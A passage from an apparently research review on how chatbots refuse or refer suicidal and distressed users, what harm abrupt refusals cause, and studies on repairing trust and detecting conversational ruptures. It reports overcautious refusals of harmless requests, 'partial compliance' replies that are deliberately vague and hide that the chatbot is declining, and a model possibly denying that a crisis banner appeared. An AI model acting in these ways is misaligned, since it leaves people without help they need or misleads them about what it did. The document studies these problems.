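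About a fifth (21.3%) had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody else to look after him if this carer went into hospital. A kinder crisis message wouldn't solve that problem, but the person might mention it if the chatbot asked what makes it hard to call.

Low take-up of referrals also occurs outside chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of 17 chatbots, notes that only a minority of people call when a crisis line appears during an online search about suicide. Developers should therefore expect many users to decline a referral at first, and plan how the chatbot will respond.

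People who do contact a crisis service may have the same problem with its human counsellors. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts complained that counsellors seemed scripted, missed the point of what they had shared, or offered resources too quickly. One compared the experience to using a customer service chatbot.

### Who wants to be handed over?

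Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves. The favourite reply acknowledged the person first and then showed standard crisis resources. People disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked best and 24.8% ranked worst.

To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the three replies that led with resources or a human (the handoff replies) from the average rank of the three that kept the conversation going. A score of +3 means someone ranked all three handoff replies highest, and −3 means they ranked all three lowest. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk.

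The people most likely to receive a crisis referral were thus the least enthusiastic about it. But their average answer was almost exactly neutral, so as a group they weren't opposed to being referred. They were also responding to an imagined conversation, and their answers can't show which reply would keep someone safe.

### What users and professionals would change

Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues suggested changes at every phase. The chatbot could explain what it can and can't do before a user confides in it, much as therapists tell new patients when they would have to break confidentiality. One professional wanted something like a medicine label, including signs that the chatbot had begun to do more harm than good.

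Before refusing, a chatbot could check what the user meant. If the subject is suicide, it could assess the risk in steps, as clinicians do, by asking whether the user has a plan, intends to carry it out, has the means, and has tried before. It would respond more forcefully as the risk rose. This might prevent some mistaken interventions, but the user would have to disclose more to a company, and someone with bad intentions could lie.

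Users wanted the chatbot to explain a refusal as its own limit rather than a response to their behaviour, and to let them keep talking. One professional would make a referral by asking which of two services the person might use, such as 988 or a crisis text line, because choosing reminds people that they have some control. Others wanted referrals to local services that the person could reach.

One professional suggested that the chatbot could check in afterwards and ask whom the user had called. They thought this might work because people wouldn't want to disappoint a chatbot they felt close to. This would rely on the kind of attachment that other professionals in the study found worrying.

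Tang and colleagues didn't test any of these ideas. They had also shown the interviewees six design recommendations drawn from the survey, which may explain some of the agreement between users and professionals.

### How common is it, and does it do lasting harm?

Nobody knows how often a refusal or referral leaves someone feeling rejected. The 13 of 32 users who had been refused were volunteers for a study of the subject, so that proportion can't be used as a general rate. Varadarajan and colleagues measured how many people had received a referral, but didn't include refusal among the 15 chatbot behaviours they asked about.

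*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems who had all had a psychologically harmful interaction with a chatbot. It identified 19 harmful chatbot behaviours, including "denial of service". One participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot refused without properly explaining why.

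The researchers also wrote a story about "Jane", a composite of several responses. Jane is recovering from alcohol dependence and asks a chatbot for help with cravings late at night. It tells her to contact a hotline. She rephrases the question, gets much the same answer, and feels that the chatbot has dismissed her own efforts to cope.

Participants said the harm had interfered with daily life in about half of the 290 experiences the researchers analysed. The effects lasted a few days in 34.1%, a few weeks in 27.6%, and up to a year or more in 7.6%. But these figures cover every kind of bad experience, including misinformation and sexual content, so they don't show how long the effects of a refusal last. Not everyone wanted fewer refusals. One of seven people with lived experience who advised the researchers thought chatbots should refuse to give any medical advice.

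*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit, found three patients who reported worse suicidal thoughts after talking to a chatbot. Several patients described its replies as dismissive. These reports justify investigation, but they can't establish that the replies made anyone worse. Depression can make a neutral message feel like a rejection, and some of these patients might have deteriorated anyway.

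No study seems to have tracked whether people came to harm or sought help after a chatbot refused or referred them. Britton and colleagues could trace what veterans did after a crisis line sent help because they had the line's records and the veterans' medical records, but a chatbot company normally has only the chat.

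## Does better wording or a later apology restore trust?

A kinder refusal might do less damage to a user's trust, and a later apology or explanation might restore lost trust. Experiments support the first idea better than the second. People rate a refusal less harshly when it comes with a reason or some help. Attempts to repair trust with words have had small effects, and most of the studies involved robots that had made a mistake.

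### Kinder refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each ask chatbots eight questions while playing a role. Each question came with an innocent or a harmful motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a book, or someone who wanted jokes to use against a particular group. The participant then read a reply that a language model had written beforehand and rated, on seven-point scales, how helpful it was and how frustrated they felt, among other things.

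| Reply | What the chatbot does | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the question | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable detail, and doesn't mention declining | Best of the four refusals |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | In between, and slightly ahead of redirection |
| Redirection | Declines and offers information on a safer, related topic | In between |
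| Direct refusal | Declines and adds nothing | Worst |

Partial compliance and direct refusal both lowered positive ratings, such as satisfaction, relative to a full answer, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. The motive people had been given made almost no difference overall. Whether the reply matched their expectations mattered most, which fits the accounts of users who were hurt because they had come to think of a chatbot as a friend.

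Partial compliance may keep users from realising that the chatbot is holding something back, though. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that looks cooperative but is "deliberately vague". Redirection also offers some help, but it admits to declining, and people liked it less. People may therefore have preferred partial compliance partly because they didn't notice the refusal, or because the reply stayed on the subject they had asked about. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the second would be much use to a developer who wants an assistant to be honest. The woman who called soft refusals "camouflaged" had noticed them and disliked them.

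Partial compliance is also a poor guide to handling a crisis. If a user asks how many pills would be fatal, even a vague answer could be dangerous. The invented user who wrote "I keep thinking about ending my life" hadn't asked for anything an assistant could partly provide. The nearest equivalent would be to give the crisis number and continue the conversation, which Zheng and colleagues didn't test.

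An explanation is easier to give honestly, but it may become less effective with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. Some replies were correct and others were invented, and most groups also saw refusals. Half the groups with refusals were told only that the AI system was unable to answer. The other half were also given a reason, either that it had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

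When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, which is still near the bottom. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. People who got four explained refusals saw each of the two reasons twice, so the reasons may have started to sound formulaic. A user who keeps mentioning suicide could see the same explanation many more times.

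Satisfaction is a doubtful target anyway, because people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than correct ones. Answers of either kind scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, while correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than invented ones. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system seem more careful, since people rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

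Neither experiment recruited people in distress. In one, participants played a role, and the other tested refusals caused by missing knowledge rather than safety rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies chatbots' refusals by their wording, leaves the effects on trust, shame and perceived support to future studies. A short, honest reason probably makes a refusal a little less unpleasant, but these results can't show how much it would help someone who is suicidal.

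### Repairing trust after a mistake

Research on regaining trust comes mostly from experiments with robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, to compare attempts to repair trust with no attempt. The attempts helped, and apologies and explanations helped most, but Esterwood considers the overall effect too small to be useful in practice.

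Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to be trustworthy. By the third mistake, none of these strategies fully restored trustworthiness, according to the World Economic Forum (2023).

A broken promise or a denial can make matters worse. *Robot Broken Promise?* reports an online study of robots whose words didn't match their gestures. People lost more trust when a robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. A short review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on handling robots' failures, reports that denial has done worse than no repair under some conditions.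 This matters for chatbots because a model with no record of a crisis banner may deny that one appeared.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people who were generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies. An apology may therefore be least effective for people who have learned to expect rejection.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues studied language model apologies directly in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025). They showed 162 online workers conversations in which a chatbot gave a woman stereotyped career advice, cited an article that didn't exist, or got a reservation time wrong. The workers then chose between two apologies at a time. One kind was just "I'm sorry", another explained how the mistake happened, and a third focused on the harm and expressed sympathy.

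The workers generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy after the stereotyped advice and had no clear preference after the invented article. In every version, the chatbot also corrected its mistake and the fictional user ended up satisfied, so the workers were choosing the best wording for a problem that the chatbot had already solved. By contrast, after a justified refusal, the user still doesn't have what they asked for.

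### When the refusal was deliberate

An assistant that refuses to help plan a suicide is doing what its developer intended, rather than making an error as a robot does when it misjudges a task. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference matters a good deal. In the experiment, 44 students, most of them Dutch, went on two simulated military missions with a guide who was supposed to steer them around explosives. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead of them.

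On one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, knowing that this exposed them to danger. The students rated, from 1 to 5, the guide's ability, benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and integrity (whether it kept to principles they found acceptable).

| Rating | Explanation given | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
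|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, ratings of its benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After it explained a choice, its integrity rating hardly moved and its benevolence rating fell further. The students had learned that the guide cared more about the schedule than about them. The pattern was the same whether the guide was a robot or a human.

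The comparison has weaknesses. Only the error explanation included an admission of failure. Every mission included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come with time. The guide's choice was also bad from the students' point of view. An assistant that gives out a crisis number is trying to protect the user, so its reason should be easier to accept. A refusal to find an ex-partner's address is closer to the guide's choice, because it puts something else ahead of what the user wants.

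People may accept being refused help if the reason is good enough. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game alongside a robot. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when the player needed it because it was helping someone else out of the building. Half the players got only the message "I'm busy," while the others got a message giving the reason. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

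Average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after the curt message and from 7.95 to 4.74 after the explanation, so knowing the reason did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who knew the reason, compared with 6.21 among the others (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to a rejection may be separate from the judgment people form later. If so, a user's angry reply right after an explanation doesn't prove that the explanation failed.

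This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a justified refusal, but it had only 19 people in each group. The explanation made little difference on a longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell by 5.79 points with the explanation and 6.35 points without it. The robot also came back after 30 seconds and helped with the remaining fires. That help probably restored much of the trust, since trust rose by about two points even among players who got the curt message. An assistant that will never provide what the user asked for can't win back trust that way, though it can still help with other things.

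An explanation seems to restore trust partly by showing what the helper cares about. "I gave you the number because you may be in danger" might reassure someone. But if the real reason were to protect the company from a lawsuit, an honest explanation might lower trust further.

### Apologising for the right thing

Apologies have a further problem when the refusal was correct. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including accepting responsibility for a wrong, no longer standing by the decision, and promising not to repeat it. An assistant that apologises for a correct refusal suggests all three, but it should refuse again if the user repeats the request. The user could reasonably see the second refusal as a broken promise.

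The assistant can still apologise for something that did go wrong. In the invented exchange, "I'm sorry I gave you that number so abruptly" could be honest, but "I'm sorry I gave you that number" would mislead the user if giving it was right. The research on errors applies more directly after a mistaken intervention. The man who mentioned that one drink now tired him hadn't asked for medical advice, and the chatbot could have admitted misunderstanding him.

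### The Compassionate Completion Standard

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a viewpoint article posted in December 2025, Ni and Yang propose a gentler way for chatbots to refuse. They use "abrupt refusal secondary harm" to mean the psychological harm a chatbot causes by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call it secondary because it comes from the safety measure rather than the user's original problem, much as a side effect comes from a treatment.

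Ni and Yang rely on an analogy with therapy. A therapist who ends treatment without a transition abandons the patient, and this can revive earlier experiences of rejection. They accept that a chatbot and its user don't have a therapeutic alliance, but argue that people who confide in a chatbot can come to feel safe with it and feel the loss when it withdraws. Their main example is an anonymous social media post by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted.

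Other users' accounts suggest this kind of hurt is real. But Ni and Yang don't measure how common it is, or how much of a person's distress comes from the refusal rather than predating it. They call for research on both.

The proposed remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, replaces a sudden refusal with ten steps. The table gives each step's purpose and the closest evidence for it.

| Step | Purpose | Nearest evidence |
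|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the safety limits early on | Prepare the user before any crisis | Analogy with informed consent; mixed results from trials of crisis plans |
| 2. Flag the risk without ending the chat | Avoid a sudden break | Analogy with therapy |
| 3. Validate the user's feelings | Calm the user by making them feel heard | Experts' ratings of what therapists should do |
| 4. Explain the safety rule in plain words | Make the limit understandable | Experiments on explained refusals |
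| 5. Offer two to four safe options | Let the user choose | Analogy with therapy |
| 6. Respond to the strength of the user's feelings in a steady tone | Avoid sounding scripted | Analogy with therapy |
| 7. Take responsibility for the limit | Keep the user from feeling blamed | Conflicting experiments on robots' mistakes |
| 8. Plan the next steps together | Make it easier to contact other people | Analogy with therapy |
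| 9. Check that the user agrees | Bring out any doubts about the plan | Analogy with therapy |
| 10. Sum up and invite the user back | Keep a sense of continuity | Analogy with therapy |

Explaining the rule has the best experimental support, but the participants in those experiments were playing a role, rating answers or playing a game. The evidence on taking responsibility is mixed. The review in *WSM-Aware HRI* favours apologies in which the robot accepts the fault, but Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment in which blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best. The sample line for this step, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you", could count as either approach, because the assistant accepts the limits as its own but someone else designed them.

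Most of the other steps rest on analogy. They may well be good ideas, since therapists have long experience with necessary interventions that upset people, but this evidence doesn't show whether they work when a chatbot takes them. Ni and Yang present the standard as a hypothesis and haven't tested it, either as a whole or step by step, so one kind sentence might do as much good as all ten steps. Ni founded a company that explores the use of AI in education and mental health, though Ni and Yang state that their proposal doesn't promote any product.

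### Steps that could delay urgent help

Someone who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance, but in Ni and Yang's sequence, a helpline first appears in the sample lines at the fifth step. An assistant could fit several steps into one message, but if it took them one at a time, the user would have to reply to the second, third and fourth steps before seeing a helpline mentioned.

The user can then choose between the helpline, a grounding exercise (calming down by concentrating on one's surroundings), and drafting a message to someone they trust. That choice might suit a person who is lonely and hopeless but in no immediate danger. Offering it to a person with pills in their hand presents a calming exercise as an alternative to emergency help.

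Some later lines give the user more chances to put off contacting anyone. At the eighth step, the user can plan what to say to another person or continue the grounding exercise. At the ninth, the assistant asks whether the plan works "right now", and a frightened person could easily answer no. In the sample closing message, the assistant praises the user for practising grounding and drafting a text, so the conversation could end warmly before the user has sent the text or spoken to anyone.

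Other lines are gentle but can be inaccurate. At the fourth step, the assistant explains that its safety rules "might limit this topic" and asks how the user feels about that. If it has already refused, or if the company has already alerted someone, "might" is misleading. The question also turns the conversation towards the rules when the assistant may not yet know whether the user is safe. At the sixth step, the assistant refers to what is "safe for both of us", although it is in no danger itself.

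An assistant's first reply could kindly acknowledge what the person has said, give the crisis number and ask whether they are in immediate danger. Acknowledgement followed by crisis resources was also the most preferred response in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. The assistant could leave slower steps, such as talking about what makes it hard to call, until the person has answered.

Ni and Yang want randomised trials to check whether the compassionate steps make high-risk conversations more dangerous by prolonging them. Such trials would also need to record how soon users see a crisis number and whether they reach someone, because a user could rate the conversation highly without contacting anyone.

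## How well do language models recognise and repair ruptures?

In one test, language models labelled the ruptures in short scripted conversations more consistently than clinicians did, but the clinicians rated the models' attempts at repair as middling. Ruptures are harder to detect in real counselling, and a user who closes the window may give no sign of one.

### A test with scripted conversations

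Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, compared three language models with 22 mental health experts. The researchers wrote 21 conversations of about five turns each, adapting material from the 3RS manual and replacing the therapist with a chatbot. Fourteen conversations contained one type of rupture, and seven combined two. In one of the 21, the user describes a fight with her sister, calls it hilarious and adds smiley emojis.

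The models were ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking. Their developers have since released stronger models. The experts included psychologists, social workers, counsellors and five doctoral students. Each expert went through seven scripts in a video call of about an hour. For each script, they named the rupture, described how they would repair it, and then rated a reply from each model.

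Lee and colleagues sorted the manual's 14 rupture markers into six categories, such as avoidance and dissatisfaction, to make the labelling easier. All three models chose the reference category every time, while the experts chose it in 73.4% of their 154 answers. The models identified the exact marker in 19 to 21 of the 21 scripts, and the experts did so in 55.8% of their answers.

### Why the models outscored the experts

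The test partly measured knowledge of the 3RS manual, so these scores don't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. Both the scripts and the correct answers came from the manual, and the models' instructions included its definition of every marker. A model could do well by matching a user's words to a definition. Several of the experts weren't familiar with the manual. Those who knew it at least moderately well chose the reference category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others, while years of clinical experience made no clear difference.

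The scripts also contained explicit signs of each rupture. The models typically quoted a phrase and assigned it to a category. The experts paid more attention to how the exchange had developed and often saw several possible readings. One pointed out that short answers might mean a client had disengaged or might just be how that client talks. Another wondered whether the user who called the fight with her sister funny was being sarcastic. In practice, a clinician could ask or might already know the client well enough to tell.

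In one script, the reference label was defensiveness, a confrontation marker, but all seven experts who saw it chose minimal response, a withdrawal marker. In another, the label was avoidant storytelling, a form of withdrawal, but six of the seven experts thought the user was rejecting the chatbot's suggestion. When experts agree this strongly on a different answer, the label may be wrong, and a model that matches it may have misread the user.

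Every script contained a rupture, and the models only had to identify its type. The study therefore can't show how often a model would wrongly see a rupture in a conversation that was going well. Most conversations with an assistant probably contain no rupture, so a model would have more chances to make this mistake than to miss or misclassify a real rupture.

### How experts rated the repairs

In the second part of the test, each model had to choose one of the ten repair strategies in the 3RS and write the chatbot's next reply in one sentence. The experts rated the replies from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective). The 462 ratings averaged 2.99.

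| Model | Exact markers right | Favourite strategies, with number of scripts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 19 of 21 | Treat the person's defensiveness as understandable (10); invite them to talk about their feelings towards the therapy (7) | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 of 21 | Admit its own part in the rupture (6); treat the person's defensiveness as understandable (5) | 3.14 |
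| Gemini 3 Thinking | 21 of 21 | Change the task or goal (11) | 2.95 |

The overall difference between the models' ratings was not quite statistically significant, and the best-rated model varied from script to script. The two strategies ChatGPT used most are the ones that therapists in the earlier consensus study recommended for the session where a rupture happens. Yet its replies scored no higher than the other models' replies, so choosing a suitable strategy evidently isn't enough to produce a good reply.

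Several experts found the replies better than they had expected. The replies often acknowledged what had happened and generally didn't make it worse. "For the first step after a rupture, I think it was okay," one said. Another liked a reply in which the chatbot told the user what it couldn't do and then what it could. That would also be a sensible way to follow a refusal.

The most common criticism was that the models offered solutions too soon. They also told users what they were feeling instead of asking. One expert objected that the replies assumed a user was in a lot of pain, and another warned that validation based on a guess "might be really off". Many thought the tone was scripted, and one compared it to a flow chart.

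The experts also noticed that the chatbot often didn't explain why it was doing something. That would matter more when an assistant gives a crisis number, because it can explain why it gave the number but can't withdraw it.

Some of these faults may come from the test itself. A one-sentence reply leaves little room to acknowledge a complaint, ask about it and explain anything. The experts could describe several steps and name as many strategies as they liked. They used all ten strategies between them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each used five and Claude used eight. The different rules must account for part of that gap. The experts' comments also suggest they knew that AI had written the replies, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling.

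A more serious problem is that nobody rated a reply written by a human, so we can't tell whether a therapist's sentence would have scored 3 or 4.5. Some evidence on human counsellors comes from *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced counsellors rated 3,836 replies that counsellors on Chinese text services had written to clients who were resisting them. Only 7% of the replies strongly conveyed the client's underlying feelings, and 41% failed to give the conversation any helpful direction. A middling score might therefore not be far below everyday practice, although the two studies used different scales and cases.

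The same study tested whether models can judge such replies, which they would need to do to check their own drafts. It measured this with F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, scored between 42% and 59% on the four qualities the counsellors had rated. A small model trained on the counsellors' ratings scored 77% to 81%.

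Li and colleagues then gave 22 novice counsellors feedback from the trained model, while 21 others revised their replies without feedback. The replies improved more with feedback. However, no client read them, and the model that wrote the feedback also scored the revisions, so the novices may have learned to write replies that the model scores highly.

### When the task is the safety intervention

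Gemini tends to change the task or goal, which is reasonable in ordinary therapy. But after a safety intervention, the task the user dislikes may be the one meant to keep them safe.

Suppose the invented user writes, "So even you won't talk to me", and the assistant answers, "You're right, let's forget the number and just talk." This reply uses a recognised repair strategy and may well please the user, but it also withdraws the crisis number at the first objection. After a refusal, the same strategy could mean providing what the assistant had just refused.

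The assistant could instead change how the user gets help, for example by suggesting a crisis text line or a call to a sister. The 3RS would count both this reply and one that drops the crisis number as changing the task, so a developer who scores repairs by strategy alone couldn't tell the safe reply from the dangerous one. Lee and colleagues' results show that changing the task is a strategy to watch for, although they modelled their scripts on therapy and didn't show that Gemini would drop a crisis number.

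*Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a rupture closer to the one in the invented exchange. The counselling model SoulChat2.0 suggested that a simulated client seek help from other people. She became defensive, questioned whether the counsellor understood her, and treated asking for help as a threat to her self-worth. The model challenged this belief too early, which made her more resistant. Once it acknowledged her heavy responsibilities and her resilience, she re-engaged and recognised that venting alone wouldn't solve her problems. This fits the experts' advice to validate first, but it is a single conversation with a simulated client designed to respond to such acknowledgement.

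### Detecting ruptures in real counselling

Real sessions are a harder test than scripted ones because nobody has written signs of rupture into them. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, a systematic review, found only four studies that tried to identify moments of rupture.

*Automatic Identification of Ruptures in Transcribed Psychotherapy Sessions* (Tsakalidis, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to detect ruptures automatically from the words of therapy sessions. It used 873 Hebrew transcripts from 68 clients of trainee therapists. After each session, the client and the therapist separately reported whether they had felt any tension, misunderstanding or disagreement. The researchers then tested how well a simple program, far less capable than a modern language model, could predict those answers from the transcript.

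The program's F-score on the clients' answers was 61.9%, barely above the 59.0% for always guessing that there had been no rupture. It beat that baseline by a wider margin on the therapists' answers, scoring 46.7% against 37.5%.

Tsakalidis and colleagues emphasise a result from 72 sessions in which the client reported a rupture and the therapist didn't. The program trained on therapists' answers flagged 29 of them, or 40%. But a program that flags many sessions will catch some of these by chance. In the 341 sessions where neither person reported a rupture, the published figures are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 3% to 40%. If the rate was 40%, the program was no better than chance at finding ruptures that therapists had missed.

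Later work on text counselling has had better results. For *RECAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled 23,930 client messages from a Chinese counselling service as cooperative or as one of 13 kinds of resistance, from a bare "Okay..." to attacks on the counsellor's competence. Resistance overlaps with rupture but isn't identical to it. *RECAP* counts a client who says "I think this approach might not work for me" as resistant, although someone who disagrees openly may still be collaborating.

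A small model trained on these labels achieved an F1 score of 91% for distinguishing resistance from cooperation, but only 67% for identifying the kind of resistance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not have this training, caught about 63% of the resistant messages and wrongly flagged about 6% and 4% of the cooperative ones, respectively. When Li and colleagues applied their trained model to a separate set of counselling conversations, more resistance was associated with a weaker relationship between client and counsellor. This suggests the labels capture something that matters to the alliance.

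Newer general-purpose models may well do better, but other research on real transcripts gives reason for caution. *Using LLMs as a clinician support for detecting defense mechanisms* (2026) found that clinicians agreed well with each other about how patients were protecting themselves from painful feelings, but ChatGPT and Gemini agreed poorly with the clinicians. In the scripted test, the models had matched the reference answers and the experts had disagreed with them.

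Broad judgments seem to be easier for language models. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports an average correlation of .66 between language models' and people's ratings of qualities such as empathy and rapport. That level of agreement is useful for studying patterns across nearly 2,000 hours of therapy, as the researchers did, but less useful for deciding whether one client has just taken offence. The highest detection rates come from simulations. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) reports detecting 96.6% of major ruptures, but the simulator's own rules determine when a rupture has happened.

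### How many alerts would be right?

When ruptures are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of the 1,000 messages an assistant receives (2%) show a rupture, and that its detector catches 80% of ruptures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other messages. It would correctly flag 16 messages and wrongly flag 49, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

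| | Detector raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a rupture | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Messages without a rupture | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts, about a quarter, are correct. The detector is fairly good, but ordinary messages are so common that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the real ruptures.

The share of alerts that are right depends on how common ruptures are, so accuracy figures from one collection of conversations can mislead in another. In the Chinese counselling messages, 43% were resistant, and 88% of GPT-4o's alerts were right. If only 2% of messages were resistant and GPT-4o made errors at the same rates, about one alert in six would be right. Künsch and colleagues' score for their pause detector doesn't depend on how common ruptures are, and they didn't choose a threshold for raising an alert,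 so their result can't show how many alerts would be right.

Human therapists raise false alarms too. In the study by Tsakalidis and colleagues, therapists and clients both rated 801 sessions. Therapists reported a rupture in 388 of them, and their clients agreed in only 108 of those (28%). Therapists also missed 72 of the 180 ruptures that clients reported. Clients don't always notice or admit a withdrawal, though, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been real ruptures.

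The harm from a false alarm depends on what the assistant does next. If it stops to ask "Have I upset you?" after every alert, three users in four will wonder why, and some may become annoyed. Adding a short question to its normal reply, such as "Was that the kind of help you wanted?", would do less damage.

A developer could also look for ruptures where they are most likely. If 30% of the messages sent straight after a refusal or referral showed a rupture, about 87% of the same invented detector's alerts would be correct. Nobody knows the true rupture rate in these messages, but it is probably well above the rate in conversations about spreadsheets. A record that the assistant has just given out a crisis number therefore helps it estimate the chance of a rupture before the user replies.

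### Evidence from real chatbot logs

No published study seems to have tested rupture detection on real chatbot conversations that clinicians had labelled. Researchers have instead searched chatbot logs for signs that users were unhappy with an answer.

Many studies in this area use WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a language model to look for dissatisfaction in 148,715 of WildChat's longer conversations. It found dissatisfaction in 9.1% of the conversations and 4.4% of the messages. The signs included asking for a revision and pointing out a factual error, so most of these users may have just wanted a better answer.

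The conversations also poorly represent those people have in a crisis. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes WildChat users as doing daily tasks. It also covers LMSYS, which was collected from a website for comparing models, the kind of site people rarely visit for comfort.

The logs do include refusals, and users' complaints about them are an unreliable measure of quality. *WildReward* (2026) found that users often reacted negatively even when a model had been right to refuse. A rupture detector should flag such a complaint, because the user may well feel rejected. But a developer who treated every complaint as evidence of a bad reply would train the model to refuse less often. Developers therefore have to judge whether a refusal was correct separately from whether the detector flagged it.

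### When the user stops writing

A rupture is hardest to detect when the user says nothing. Suppose the invented user reads the crisis number and closes the window without typing "So even you won't talk to me". The log would end with the assistant's message, just as it would if the user had called the crisis line, fallen asleep, lost their connection or harmed themselves.

When a client goes quiet, a therapist can see their face and ask what is wrong. An app can measure how long a user takes to reply, but a ten-minute gap may only mean that the user is making dinner, and by the time the gap is long enough to be worrying, the user may have left.

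*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) assumes that a chatbot's reply was probably poor if the user quits after it, though it acknowledges that this is a coarse measure. That may be a fair guess for small talk, but after a crisis referral it could count against the assistant every time a user left to phone for help. Treating silence as success would be just as misleading, because it would reward the assistant for driving people away before they could complain.

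Silent departures can be common in text counselling with human counsellors. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,207 first sessions with Open Up, a free service in Hong Kong mainly for young people. About a third of the users had thought about hurting or killing themselves in the previous two weeks. In 28.6% of sessions, the user left without saying so or agreeing with the counsellor to finish. The true share of all contacts that ended this way may be higher, because the study excluded those with fewer than four exchanges, which made up two thirds of the total. Some of those people may never have intended to talk, but others may have given up almost at once.

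Fu and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each message as positive, neutral or negative, and grouped the sessions by how the user's mood changed. In the largest group (63%), users became more negative as they described their problems and then recovered towards the end. In 18% of sessions, their mood fell and stayed low. The odds of users leaving early were nearly ten times as high in this group as in the largest one.

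Some people probably leave because the conversation is making them feel worse, but the method would produce part of the link between leaving and falling scores by itself. Scores typically fall and then recover during a session, so if someone leaves at the low point, the record shows only the fall. They also don't write the "thank you, goodbye" that raises the score at the end of other sessions. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't ask people why they had left.

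Fu and colleagues suggest predicting how a session will go while it is under way, so that the counsellor can change approach. An assistant could similarly watch for answers that get shorter or more hopeless, and ask about them before the user leaves. This would help only users who write several messages, because the assistant has to compare their answers over time. It would not help a person who mentions suicide in their first message and leaves after the first reply.

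A developer could still learn which wording ends more conversations by randomly giving large numbers of users one of two clinically acceptable crisis messages and comparing how many leave after each. This would not identify who felt rejected. To find out whether the departures were good or bad, the developer would also need to know what people did next. It could ask those who came back whether they had reached anyone, but it would have no answers from those who never returned.

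## How could a model be trained to notice and repair ruptures?

Researchers have tried each step needed to train a model to repair ruptures, but nobody seems to have combined the steps or applied them to conversations that follow a safety intervention. They can now simulate clients who take offence, and several groups have trained small models on whole conversations with simulated users. These models do much better with simulated users, but a test with real people suggests such gains can disappear outside the simulation.

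### A simulator with ruptures built in

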